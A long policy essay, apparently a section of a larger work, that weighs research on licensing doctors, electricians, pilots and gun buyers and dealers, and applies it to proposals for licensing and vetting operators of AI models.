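American doctors must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination. John Norcini and colleagues tested whether patients do better when their doctors scored higher on it, using data on 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for serious conditions such as heart failure and stroke. The odds of dying in hospital were about 5.5 per cent lower when the doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the gap between an average doctor and one who outscored five-sixths of doctors.

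Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the data with a method that allows for differences between hospitals. They found a similar reduction, 6 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 11 per cent. About 2.7 per cent of the patients died, so the reduction amounts to one to two fewer deaths per thousand patients. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in the risk of death, and differences between hospitals for about 12 per cent.

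Researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the examination, worked on both studies. The medical blog post *Journal Club* (The Sheriff of Sodium, 2024) points out that candidates' fees paid for the Norcini study and that outsiders cannot repeat it because they lack access to the scores. Its main objection is that the study attributes each patient's outcome to one doctor, although colleagues cover shifts, specialists give advice and nurses do much of the work. It also argues that high scores help doctors get into better training programmes, which might explain any difference in their patients' survival. The reanalysis addresses part of the hospital problem but not these objections.

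A bigger problem for judging licensing is that every doctor in the data had passed the examination. The studies compare doctors who passed with high scores to those who passed with low ones, and include no patients treated by people who failed. They make it more plausible that the examination keeps out some dangerous doctors, but they don't measure how many lives this saves.

Two other studies suggest that examinations measure something that matters in practice. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, found that doctors' examination scores predicted whether their hospital patients survived, while the ratings supervisors gave them during training did not. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked low marks in postgraduate examinations to later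 disciplinary action. Disciplinary action is closer to a measure of carefulness, because regulators discipline doctors for unprofessional conduct as well as for poor treatment.

### Immigrant doctors in Israel

A demanding licence can also change who applies. Around 12,500 doctors from the Soviet Union arrived in Israel between October 1989 and August 1993. The health ministry generally required those with less than 20 years' experience to pass an examination. Those with more could instead work under observation for six months, after which they were almost certain to get a licence. Kugler and Sauer (2005), in *Doctors without Borders?*, used survey data on 731 of these immigrants and found that 73 per cent of the examination group obtained a licence, compared with 89 per cent of the observation group.

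Doctors just above and just below the 20-year cut-off were otherwise similar, which made it something like an experiment. A simple comparison suggested that a licence roughly doubled a doctor's earnings, but comparisons that relied on the cut-off suggested a much bigger gain, between 180 and 340 per cent. Kugler and Sauer attribute the difference between these estimates to who chose to get licensed. They estimate that the typical licensed immigrant would have earned about 760 shekels a month without the licence, while the typical unlicensed one was earning about 1,200. People with good alternatives tended to skip relicensing, so Kugler and Sauer conclude that stricter requirements may lower the average quality of doctors.

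That conclusion depends on a questionable measure of medical ability. The study has no data on patients, so it uses what people could earn outside medicine, but someone who would prosper as a teacher or technician isn't necessarily a better surgeon. The finding about who applies is more convincing than the finding about quality. A licence for AI operators could also put off people with good alternatives, since a very good penetration tester may have enough other work to ignore a tedious application.

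### Electricians

The most striking result against licensing comes from Carroll and Gaston's *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received* (1981), which found that American states with stricter rules for electricians had more electrocutions. The usual explanation is that strict rules make electricians scarcer and more expensive, so more people attempt their own repairs. Stokes presents this as established fact in *Electrician Licensing In Missouri*, an article for a free-market think tank.

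The explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it compares different states instead of following each one through a change in its law. States with strict rules may have older houses or more dangerous industries, and some may have tightened their rules because so many people were dying. Electrocutions also include accidents unrelated to household wiring, such as a crane touching a power line.

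Two studies that Anderson and colleagues describe do not support Stokes's further claim that strict dental licensing is associated with poor dental hygiene. One compared Air Force recruits from different states and found that their teeth were no better or worse where licensing was strict, although basic dental work cost more. The other, by Carroll and Gaston themselves, examined naval recruits and found little evidence that licensing affected oral hygiene.

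Morris Kleiner and Kyoung Won Park studied electricians' own safety in *Life, Limbs, and Licensing*, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Licensing could plausibly make electricians safer, since trainees spend about a tenth of their class time on health and safety. The study used two national datasets covering 1992 to 2007: a survey of workplace injuries and a count of workplace deaths. A related report, CPWR's *Occupational Licensing and Injuries and Death in Construction* (2010), also covers plumbers. Kleiner and Park followed states over time as their rules changed, which is a better design than Carroll and Gaston's single snapshot, but the study covers only harm to workers and leaves out harm to customers, such as house fires.

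Kleiner and Park did not find that licensing made the trade clearly safer. The Mackinac Center, another free-market think tank, reports that Kleiner said none of his research on state licensing laws had found a positive effect on public health or safety. Kleiner is a prominent critic of licensing, but he is also among those who have studied it most.

### Pilots

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. As the plane slowed dangerously, a warning device shook the captain's control column. He pulled the column back when he should have pushed it forward, and the plane stalled. Congress responded by requiring airline first officers to hold the same type of certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Before the rule took effect in 2013, first officers could start with about 250. Military pilots and graduates of approved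 aviation courses can qualify with fewer than 1,500.

Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours, so the rule would not have grounded either of them that night. It might have delayed the captain's hiring some years earlier, but the many hours he had flown since then did not prevent his fatal mistake. A pilot can gain hours by towing advertising banners along a beach in good weather, which is poor practice for recovering an airliner from a stall. Another part of the reform addressed the problem more directly by requiring candidates to take a course that includes simulator training on stalls.

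The accident record does not show whether the rule helped. From the Colgan crash until January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. But this period began in 2009, four years before the rule applied, and airlines also changed their rest rules and training during it. With so few crashes, the effect of even a useful rule would be hard to detect. Rupp and Tan studied the legislation using flight delays instead and found mixed results. Delays are a poor measure of safety, though, since a careful pilot may wait for a storm to pass.

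The government has also loosened one requirement for private pilots. Since May 2017, a scheme called BasicMed has let many of them fly without renewing a medical certificate from a doctor approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Instead, they see an ordinary doctor every four years and take an online medical course every two. The scheme covers only small aircraft, and pilots must have held an FAA medical certificate at some point since July 2006. The FAA later found no significant difference in accidents between BasicMed pilots and those who held the ordinary certificate.

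This suggests that the stricter medical check added little, at least for people who had passed it before. But few light-aircraft accidents result from a pilot falling ill, so a moderate increase in such accidents could escape notice. BasicMed pilots also chose the scheme themselves. They still need a pilot's licence and regular reviews of their flying, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if anyone could fly. It also tells us nothing about pilots who crash deliberately.

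### Wider surveys

The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, lists research on licensing and quality in its *Appendix C*. The 29 entries cover teachers, estate agents, florists and others. The firm classes 5 as finding that licensing improved quality, 3 as finding that it made quality worse, 12 as finding no effect and 9 as mixed. Two of the "no effect" entries, on florists and tour guides, are the firm's own reports. The list omits research on doctors' exam scores that would support licensing, as well as Carroll and Gaston's findings on electrocutions and the research on Israeli doctors, which would weaken the case for it.

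A count like this gives a study of florists' bouquets the same weight as a study of mothers' deaths. Most of the entries measure outcomes such as test scores, customer complaints or online ratings, and few measure serious harm. Many also compare stricter licensing with looser licensing, so they can't show what would happen without licensing. Even so, the count makes it hard to argue that licensing usually brings a large improvement.

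One of the "no effect" entries is a large study by Chiara Farronato and colleagues of an online marketplace for home improvements. Customers could see whether a tradesperson had a verified licence, but their choices depended much more on reviews and prices. Where licensing rules were stricter, there was less competition, prices were higher, and customers were no more satisfied. Perhaps reviews had already solved much of Akerlof's problem. But reviews are better at revealing a rude or late electrician than a bad connection behind a wall, and a careless AI operator's mistakes would be similarly hard for a client to see.

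Kleiner and Soltas (2019), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to weigh all the costs and benefits of licensing by comparing occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing destroys about 12 per cent of the total value that such an occupation creates for workers and consumers. Consumers did seem to value licensed work more, which offset about four-fifths of the increase in prices. So licensing may well have raised quality, or at least buyers' confidence in it, but not by enough to justify the cost.

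Their estimate is of little use for judging licensing in the most dangerous jobs, such as surgery, because every state licenses those. It is also based on what workers and customers gain or lose, so it would leave out most of the harm to strangers that an AI licence is supposed to prevent.

### Where licensing has helped

Three things seem to separate the midwives from the less successful cases, and one is how skilled people were to begin with. Many midwives had no formal training, and a few simple rules could prevent fatal infections. A modern dentist already has years of education, and an airline recruit with 250 hours has already passed several flying tests, so an extra requirement has less to improve.

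The content of the test matters too. Research by Alex Maurizi, summarised by the Center for Growth and Opportunity, found that a licensing exam for California building contractors hardly changed in 11 years, and half of it did not change at all. Some candidates passed by studying old questions without learning the trade. The 1,500-hour rule has a similar weakness, since it counts experience that may have little to do with flying an airliner. Midwives, by contrast, learned how to handle births.

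Inspection after the licence is granted probably matters too. Midwife licensing had its clearest effect in cities, where enforcement was stricter. Airline pilots have regular simulator checks, which may be one reason extra flight hours at entry make so little visible difference. Some licensing systems require the work itself to be inspected. In Kleiner's example, an unlicensed electrician may do many installations as long as a licensed one inspects them and certifies that they are safe.

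These patterns come from a handful of cases, and nobody has tested the three conditions separately. The evidence that examinations are useful is especially mixed. Doctors' scores predict their patients' survival, yet midwives did no better in states that examined them than in states that gave them basic instruction. This may be because doctors have far more to know than the hygiene rules midwives followed in 1910, so a written exam can reveal more about a doctor.

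### A competence test for AI operators

For an AI operator, being careful mostly means not letting other people misuse the system. An employee may leave an API key in code she publishes online, or share a login with a friend. A company may connect a powerful model to a customer-service chatbot and give strangers more access than it intended. A penetration tester may accept a job from a client who doesn't own the system being tested. In each case an honest operator makes misuse easier for someone else, and a competence test could plausibly help prevent the mistake.

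How much a short course helped would depend on who took it. Penetration testers who qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier mostly know how to protect passwords already, because stealing them is part of their job, so they are more like the modern dentists. An accountancy firm that has just given an AI agent access to its clients' files is more like the untrained midwife, and an afternoon's instruction might prevent several obvious mistakes. The "AI driver's licence" proposed by Joshua W and his co-authors, which involves a short online course and an exam, therefore looks more promising for teaching beginners than for testing experts.

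Evidence from ordinary computer security suggests that training makes even beginners only slightly more careful. In 2025 Grant Ho and colleagues reported an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Over eight months, they sent more than 19,500 employees simulated phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away their passwords. Trained staff fell for the emails less often than untrained staff, but the difference was less than two percentage points. The employees presumably did not want to be tricked, and most would probably have passed a written test on phishing, though a licence might motivate people more because they could lose it.

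A written test would also go out of date quickly. California's contractors could use old questions because building methods change slowly, but an AI examination based on last year's models might leave out the main risks of this year's. A practical test would be better. An examiner could give the candidate an agent with too many permissions and see whether she notices, or have an actor pose as a client and see whether she asks for proof that he owns the system. These tests cost more to run, and somebody would have to keep rewriting them.

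AI companies can enforce some precautions through software, which health officials could not do with midwives' hand-washing in 1910. A company can refuse every login that lacks a second form of identification, and can make old access keys stop working. Existing access schemes already impose some security conditions this way. Testing whether people remember to take a precaution adds little when software can enforce it. A test is more useful for decisions that software handles badly, such as whether a client's story makes sense.

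Continued inspection may be the most promising part of a licence. A city inspector could visit a midwife only occasionally, while an AI company can record everything an operator asks its model to do. The company could warn an operator whose account use suddenly changes, or suspend one that keeps leaking keys. It could also do this without a licence, for any customer whose identity it has checked. A licence would add the threat of losing access to every company's models, which should make careless firms more careful.

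The midwives' results give a rough idea of how much this could reduce misuse. Suppose a fifth of all misuse came through the accounts of careless but honest operators (an invented figure), and licensing reduced that misuse by 18 per cent, the rough estimate for the midwives' own patients. Total misuse would fall by less than 4 per cent. The real effect would probably be smaller, because a thief who can't get into one account can try another.

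## Can a licence screen out people who mean harm?

A licensing board can test whether a candidate is able to fly a plane or secure a server, but it can't observe how he plans to use that skill. Premise 2 requires the board to refuse or deter people who mean harm, and a competence test does neither. In two well-documented aviation cases, pilots whom examiners had correctly judged able to fly used their training to kill.

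### The hijackers of September 2001

All four men who flew the hijacked airliners on 11 September 2001 held US pilot certificates. Mohamed Atta and Marwan al-Shehhi trained at a school in Venice, Florida, from July 2000 and obtained commercial certificates that December. Hani Hanjour had held a commercial certificate since 1999, and Ziad Jarrah had a private pilot's certificate. Examiners had tested their knowledge and flying, and doctors had checked their health, but none of these checks covered their reasons for learning to fly.

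The only official query about a hijacker's pilot certificate concerned his competence. In early 2001 a manager at an Arizona flight school told the FAA that Hanjour's English and flying seemed too poor for the certificate he held. An inspector confirmed that the certificate was genuine. Two other hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, took flying lessons in San Diego but made so little progress that they gave up. The difficulty of flying kept them from becoming pilots, but al-Qaeda found other pilots and gave these two a different role.

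Flight school staff who met students in person were sometimes better at spotting suspicious ones than the paperwork checks were. In August 2001 staff at a Minnesota school grew suspicious of Zacarias Moussaoui, who had paid largely in cash for time in a Boeing 747 simulator although he had never qualified to fly even a small plane. They called the FBI, and the authorities arrested him on an immigration charge. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring with al-Qaeda. The staff had noticed a mismatch between his purchase and his background, a clue about intent that no flying test would detect.

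Congress responded to the attacks by requiring security checks on foreign flight students. The Justice Department ran the checks at first, and only for training on larger aircraft. In 2004 the Transportation Security Administration took over and extended them to small ones. Foreign students now submit fingerprints and passport details, and the agency compares them with criminal, immigration and terrorism records before training can begin. American students only have to prove their citizenship.

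Screening flight students would probably not have stopped the September 11 plot. None of the four pilots was on a US terrorist watch list while he trained, so a search of the lists would probably have cleared them all. A closer look at immigration papers might have delayed Atta and al-Shehhi, who began their courses as visitors, without student visas. The notices approving their change to student status reached the Florida school in March 2002, six months after the attacks.

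The new checks have had gaps too. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that some foreigners had obtained pilot certificates without going through them. Foreign military trainees go through a separate process, and in December 2019 one of them, Saudi air force officer Mohammed Alshamrani, shot and killed three sailors at a naval air station in Florida. The Justice Department later concluded that he had adopted extremist views by 2015, two years before he arrived in the United States.

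No civilian foreign student has repeated the 2001 attack. But airlines also strengthened their cockpit doors, and passengers became much more willing to fight back, so this can't be attributed to the vetting alone.

### The Germanwings co-pilot

Andreas Lubitz was a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings, and his instructors had rated his flying above average. On 24 March 2015 he waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. The captain could not get back in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. All 150 people on board died.

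Unlike the hijackers, Lubitz had been checked for something close to the real danger. He had interrupted his training in 2008 because of depression. When he returned the next year, he received a medical certificate that would become invalid if the illness came back. In late 2014 he developed symptoms again and saw several private doctors, one of whom recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. Lubitz told neither the airline nor the doctors who certify pilots, and the private doctors did not report him.

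French accident investigators thought he probably feared losing his career, and noted that he had no insurance against the lost income. German rules also left doctors unsure when a danger to the public outweighed a patient's confidentiality. The threat of losing a licence is supposed to make holders behave, but it had given a sick man a reason to hide his illness. An AI company's customers could also have a reason to hide problems. OpenAI requires its biology customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours, but a laboratory that fears losing its access may prefer to deal with a suspect employee quietly.

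European regulators at first recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, then let airlines decide. Later rules required random alcohol tests, a psychological assessment of pilots before they start flying for an airline, and support programmes that offer pilots confidential help from colleagues. The support programmes may be the most useful of these, since a pilot can get help before he starts lying. A psychological assessment at hiring can't detect a plan that someone forms years later, and Lubitz probably had no such plan when he qualified.

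### Permits to buy a handgun

The strongest evidence for premise 2 comes from American gun laws. Federal law requires licensed dealers to check a buyer's record but exempts private sellers. Some states go further with permit-to-purchase laws, which require buyers to get a permit from a public authority, usually the police, before buying a gun, even from a private seller.

Connecticut adopted a licensing law for handgun buyers in October 1995. Applicants had to appear in person, give fingerprints and take eight hours of safety training, according to *Evidence You that Handgun Purchaser Licensing and Bans of High-Capacity Magazines Saves*, a set of slides by Webster (2022), a Johns Hopkins researcher who co-wrote many of the studies. A permit lasted five years, and the state could revoke it. Missouri had required buyers to apply in person to the local sheriff since 1921, but repealed its law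 in August 2007.

To estimate what would have happened without Connecticut's law, Kara Rudolph and colleagues built a "synthetic Connecticut", a weighted mix of other states whose earlier homicide trends had tracked the real state's. According to their abstract, reproduced on the site beSpacific, the law cut gun homicides by an estimated 40 per cent over its first ten years. Other homicides did not fall, which is consistent with the law, rather than a general decline in violence, being responsible.

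VerBruggen (2015), in *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?*, pointed out that synthetic Connecticut consisted mostly of Rhode Island, which had an odd spike in murders just after Connecticut's law took effect. Maryland, the next largest part, had its own rise in crime as Rhode Island's subsided. The 40 per cent figure therefore depends on the assumption that Connecticut would have shared both crime waves without the law. NSSF (2015), the firearm industry's trade association, called it "wildly implausible" that one modest change in the law could have such an effect, and added that criminals do not follow rules about permits and safety courses.

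VerBruggen's objection is serious, but it doesn't refute the result, because Rudolph and colleagues also ran a simpler comparison that did not weight the states and still found a fall, though a smaller one. Alexander McCourt and colleagues later followed Connecticut for 22 years and estimated the reduction at 28 per cent.

Missouri offers a test in the other direction. Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019), in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History*, compared it with the eight states on its borders. They worried that the recession of 2008 might have affected violent states differently from peaceful ones, so they split the neighbours into a group with more gun homicides than Missouri and a group with fewer. They made the split using data from 1994 to 1998, before the period under study. These are the rates per 100,000 people:

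| | 1999–2007 | 2008–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 4.7 | 6.1 | +1.4 |
| Neighbours with more gun homicides | 5.2 | 5.3 | +0.1 |
| Neighbours with fewer gun homicides | 2.7 | 3.2 | +0.5 |

If Missouri had followed its more violent neighbours, its rate would have reached 4.8, so the repeal would account for the remaining 1.3, a 27 per cent increase. If it had followed the more peaceful ones, the rate would have reached 5.2, and the repeal would account for 0.9, or 17 per cent. The true effect should lie between 17 and 27 per cent if the only distortion is the recession, or anything else that widened or narrowed the gap between violent and peaceful states. Allowing for chance widens the range to between 11 and 35 per cent.

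The researchers then pretended that other states had repealed a permit law on the same day. Of the 37 states they could compare with more violent neighbours, only Delaware showed a bigger jump than Missouri. Of the 38 they could compare with more peaceful neighbours, only Delaware and Oklahoma did.

Missouri also adopted a "stand your ground" law in 2007, which widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence. Of the sixteen other states that passed similar laws around that time, only Oklahoma had a bigger increase than Missouri in either comparison. The 2014 unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, may have made policing less effective, but the state's rate had already risen more than its neighbours' by 2013.

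McCourt and colleagues compared Missouri with a synthetic Missouri and found a much larger increase in gun homicides, 47 per cent. According to Webster's slides, the same study found that homicides without guns also rose, by 18 per cent. A permit law should have little effect on stabbings, so something else was probably making Missouri more violent. If it also raised gun homicides by 18 per cent, the repeal would explain an increase of about 25 per cent (1.47 divided by 1.18). This correction is rough, and data up to 2010 had shown almost no change in homicides without guns.

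### How strong is the gun evidence?

*Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 studies that built synthetic states or countries and called the evidence for permit laws "compelling". But it noted that all its permit studies cover only Connecticut and Missouri. A handful of researchers produced much of this literature, and one of them co-wrote seven of the 17 studies.

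Research on other states has reached similar results but has its own problems. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* linked adopting a permit law, as Maryland did, to a 32 per cent fall in firearm injuries, but it covered only people who survived long enough to reach hospital. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* followed states over time and linked permit requirements to fewer gun homicides. It warns, however, that states where killings are already falling may be the ones most willing to pass a permit law.

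The research organisation RAND currently rates the evidence on permit laws as "limited" for both gun homicides and homicides overall, a grade below "moderate" and "supportive", as Napoletano (2026) reports in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*. When RAND (2026) published the rating in January, it said that its confidence in these laws had increased since earlier editions. The effects are hard to estimate partly because there are only 50 states to compare and homicides are rare enough for chance to obscure the results, as RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains. County Health Rankings reviews much the same research in *Firearm licensing laws* and rates the evidence "strong".

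RAND's caution seems justified, but permits most likely do prevent some killings. The Missouri estimates also give a rough lower limit for *d*, the share of misuse whose perpetrators the licensing body refuses or deters. An increase of 17 to 27 per cent after the repeal implies that the permit had been preventing about 15 to 21 per cent of the gun homicides that would otherwise have happened. This figure already allows for killers who got a gun some other way, so it corresponds to the whole product *s* × *d* × *n*, and no factor can be smaller than that product. If the estimates are right, the permit system refused or deterred people who would have committed at least about 15 per cent of these homicides.

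### How a permit could work without reading minds

A sheriff's office cannot tell what an applicant plans to do with a handgun. If permits save lives, they must do it in some way other than detecting intent, and researchers have suggested several.

When a buyer applies in person, an official can compare his face with his ID. Fingerprints link him to any criminal record, even if he gives a false name. This catches people with a violent past, who are much more likely to commit violence again. It can't catch first offenders, so the hijackers who flew the planes in September 2001 would have passed.

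A gun permit often takes days longer than a dealer's check, which can be almost instant, and a furious or suicidal person may calm down in that time. Evidence on suicide supports this. McCourt and colleagues estimated that gun suicides were 33 per cent lower in Connecticut with the permit law and 24 per cent higher in Missouri without it. Napoletano reports that RAND finds moderate evidence that waiting periods alone reduce gun suicides and total homicides.

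The permit may also deter people from supplying guns to criminals. In a straw purchase, someone with a clean record buys a gun for someone who can't legally buy one. A buyer who has given the police her fingerprints has more reason to expect a visit if officers find the gun at a crime scene. Webster considers this deterrent a key part of how permits work. After Maryland introduced its permit, the number of guns that turned up in crimes within a year of their sale in the state fell by 76 per cent. In Missouri, such quick diversion doubled after the state repealed its permit law. In Baltimore, 40 per cent of people on parole or probation said that Maryland's law had made it harder to get a gun. The law can therefore work on suppliers even if no criminal applies for a permit, which answers the NSSF's point.

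These effects are hard to separate. Pennsylvania and Maryland required background checks on all handgun sales in the 1990s without requiring permits, and gun deaths showed no clear change. Webster attributes this to buyers applying through a dealer, without meeting the police or giving fingerprints. Degli Esposti and colleagues instead emphasise that many people ignored such laws and officials rarely enforced them. RAND rates the evidence for background checks above the evidence for permits, so the record check may still have an effect.

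Some of this would carry over to AI. Anthropic already asks some applicants for a live selfie, though this is a weak substitute for visiting the sheriff in person. It aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks, and a sacked employee might calm down in that time, but someone who has planned a break-in for months can wait. Criminal records would also be less useful than they are for guns. Gun violence often involves local people whom the police already know, whereas a hacker may have no record or may live in a country that would never share it.

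### Refusing the few among the many

When very few applicants mean harm, even an accurate check can refuse far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for a licence and 100 of them are dangerous. The check catches 90 per cent of the dangerous applicants and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of everyone else. These figures are invented, and they overstate how accurate a test of intent is likely to be.

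The check stops 90 dangerous people and lets 10 through. It also refuses 5 per cent of the other 999,900 applicants, which is 49,995 honest people, or about 555 for each dangerous person caught. A refused applicant is therefore almost certainly innocent, even though the check is right about 95 per cent of the time.

One remedy is to check only the people who want the riskiest capabilities. Suppose 10,000 of the million apply for a special tier that helps with writing exploits, and everyone else uses a version that refuses such work. The result depends on how many of the dangerous people want that tier:

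| Who faces the check | Applicants | Dangerous applicants | Caught | Honest people refused | Honest refusals per person caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 49,995 | about 555 |
| A tier that attracts half of the dangerous people | 10,000 | 50 | 45 | about 498 | about 11 |
| A tier that attracts them no more than anyone else | 10,000 | 1 | 0.9 | about 500 | about 555 |

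Making the tier smaller cuts the number of honest people refused by about 99 per cent in either case. But the check refuses fewer honest people for each dangerous one it stops only if a higher proportion of the tier's applicants are dangerous. That seems likely for exploit-writing and much less likely for a general writing assistant. This is a good reason for companies to vet people for particular kinds of work, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, instead of vetting every customer.

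In the middle row, 50 dangerous people never face the narrow check, so only the ordinary version's refusals could stop them.

Another remedy is to run a second check on everyone who fails the first. If the second check were just as accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's, it would cut the number of people wrongly refused from 49,995 to about 2,500. It would also clear nine of the 90 dangerous people who had been refused. In practice the mistakes would overlap. For example, a tester with no public record of her work would look suspicious both times.

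Criminals have a better chance of getting a licence if they can apply repeatedly. Anthropic lets a failed applicant try again after seven days. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, a criminal would have a better than even chance of getting in within seven attempts. The real odds are lower because a competent reviewer would recognise the same documents, but the applicant also learns what to fix. A single licensing body could at least keep a record of every refusal.

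### Being named and logged

Screening is meant to identify dangerous people before they get access. Deterrence can affect people who passed the screening, including those who were harmless when they applied. For example, a penetration tester who falls out with a client might think about using Claude to break into the client's network. She may drop the idea if she knows that Anthropic has her passport details and a record of her prompts, even if Anthropic never learns that she was tempted.

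Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Logging therefore deters misuse only as far as users believe someone could trace the harm to them. Police who recover a gun can use its serial number to find the first buyer, but an investigator who finds exploit code on a victim's server may not know that an AI model wrote it, let alone which company to ask.

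An AI company, by contrast, can watch for suspicious requests as they arrive. Nobody could monitor Lubitz's actions this way. On the outbound flight that morning, he repeatedly set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet for a few seconds at a time, apparently as a rehearsal. The flight recorder stored every setting, but investigators read it only after the crash.

Deterrence fails with people who don't expect to face the consequences. Lubitz and the hijackers meant to die. Hackers who work for a government may have its protection, and a court in California, for example, can do little to an officer in Pyongyang. State-backed groups are also better than most at passing the screen. If they cause a large share of the harm, a licence could stop most would-be offenders without preventing most of the harm.

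Stolen identities defeat deterrence because investigators will start with the wrong person, so the thief may feel safer than he would with no log at all. A licensing body can reduce this risk with hardware security keys and repeated identity checks, but these protect better against an outsider who steals a login than against a licence holder who lends or sells one. The seller is much like a straw purchaser, and might be deterred if she expected the licensing body to hold her responsible for what the buyer did.

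## What people do when the licensed channel is closed

Premise 3 requires that when a licensing body correctly refuses someone who means harm, he can't get the same capability elsewhere. Guns offer the longest record on this question, because American dealers need a federal licence and the police can often trace a gun found at a crime scene to its first sale. The clearest test comes from a painkiller that its maker redesigned in 2010.

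### Substitution and diversion

A man turned away by a gun dealer can build a gun from a kit. This is substitution, which means moving to another source when a licensed channel is closed or costly. He can also ask his girlfriend, who has a clean record, to buy a gun and give it to him. This is diversion, because the gun reaches him through someone who got it with permission. Closer supervision of dealers may reduce diversion, but it doesn't stop him from building a gun himself.

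How many people switch depends on the price and quality of the alternative, the risk of using it, and how badly they want it. Suppose an illegal gun costs $400, is 80 per cent as useful as one from a shop, and carries a risk of arrest that a buyer would pay $300 to avoid. It is then worth buying only for someone who values a shop-bought gun at more than $875. A teenager who wants to impress his friends and values a gun at $500 gives up, but a gang member who thinks his life depends on having one and values it at $5,000 still buys. If the police doubled the risk, the threshold would rise from $875 to $1,250. If instead the illegal gun were as good as the legal one, the threshold would fall to $700. Whatever the figures, the people who give up are the less determined ones.

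Suppliers respond too. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) gives the example of methamphetamine. When governments restricted particular ingredients, the drug's price rose only briefly, because producers switched to unregulated ones. A study that ends soon after a channel closes can therefore miss much of the eventual substitution.

### The federal dealer licence

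Anyone in the business of dealing in guns needs a licence from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). A licensed dealer must generally put each buyer through the FBI's instant background check and keep records that let the police trace the gun later. ATF can inspect the dealer's premises. A security firm that ran a licensed AI model for clients would be in a similar position to the dealer, who holds the licence while customers go through the check.

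For 25 years a US gun dealer's licence was easy to get. According to ATF's *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000), it cost $10 a year, and the agency had to issue one within 45 days to anyone aged 21 or over who had business premises and could legally own a gun. By 1992 there were more than 284,000 licence holders. Many had no real business and wanted the licence because it let them buy guns from other states, sometimes at wholesale prices. Others bought guns in bulk, sold them without records and disappeared.

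In 1993 Congress raised the fee for a three-year gun dealer's licence to $200. In 1994 it began to require applicants to submit photographs and fingerprints and to show that their business would comply with state and local law. ATF also inspected more dealers. *No Deal*, a report by the Violence Policy Center, which favours gun control, counts 245,628 basic dealer licences in 1994 and 63,881 in 2002, a fall of 74 per cent.

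Few of these dealers left because ATF had judged them dangerous. A 1996 federal audit, *Federal Firearms Licensees*, found that applications abandoned or withdrawn by dealers and would-be dealers far outnumbered ATF's licence denials and revocations. Many had little business to lose, since 46 per cent of licensees in 1992 had not sold a gun in the previous year.

Koper's *Federal Legislation and Gun Markets* (2002) examined whether the dealers who left had been supplying criminals. Koper listed every dealer active in summer 1994 and counted the police traces since 1990 that led to each. The dealers who later left had supplied about a third of the traced guns. Gun crime was falling sharply nationwide at the time, so the reforms may have contributed.

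But the dealers who dropped out were not obviously worse than other dealers. Their guns did not reach criminals any faster, and Koper could not tell whether those guns were more likely to be used in a crime. They also greatly outnumbered the roughly 83,200 retail dealers and pawnbrokers who remained in 1998, so the third of traced guns that came from them was less than their share. Their customers could usually go to another shop. The study shows that the reforms closed a channel that had supplied many crime guns, but it does not show how many criminals then went without a gun.

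### Lax dealers and their customers

ATF found that 1.2 per cent of dealers accounted for over 57 per cent of the crime guns traced to current dealers in 1998. Closing those shops, about a thousand in all, would not necessarily cut off most of the supply, because a large shop will have sold more crime guns than a small one even if its owner is scrupulous.

In *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, Laqueur, McCort and colleagues (2023) linked records of more than 380,000 guns recovered between 2010 and 2021 to the state's sales records, which let them adjust for dealers' sales. Before the adjustment, 10 per cent of dealers accounted for 95 per cent of the crime guns. After it, about 12.5 per cent accounted for close to a quarter. Some shops do seem to attract riskier customers, since dealers whose buyers failed more background checks also sold more guns that later turned up in crimes.

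One such shop, in Milwaukee, voluntarily stopped selling certain cheap, low-quality handguns. According to Giffords, another group that favours gun control, the number of crime guns recently sold by that dealer fell by 73 per cent, and the flow of newly trafficked guns in the city fell by 44 per cent. If buyers had simply gone to other shops, the city's total would hardly have changed.

These two figures put a rough upper limit on the share of lost guns that other sources replaced. If the dealer had supplied all of the city's newly trafficked guns, its change would have removed 73 of every 100. The city's total fell by only 44, so other sources would have replaced 29 of the 73, or 40 per cent. If the dealer had supplied fewer of the guns, the share replaced would be smaller. This assumes that both figures count the same sort of gun and that nothing else was reducing trafficking at the time.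 Still, it seems that most of the lost guns were not replaced, even though other shops sold handguns.

Webster, Vernick and a colleague compared 54 cities to see whether dealer oversight had a similar effect more widely. Everytown, which also campaigns for stricter gun laws, reports that their main finding was 64 per cent less trafficking within a state where dealers faced strong regulation and oversight. Regulating private handgun sales was also associated with less trafficking, but limiting people to buying one handgun a month was not. The cities differed in many other ways, including how many residents owned guns, so oversight may not explain the whole difference.

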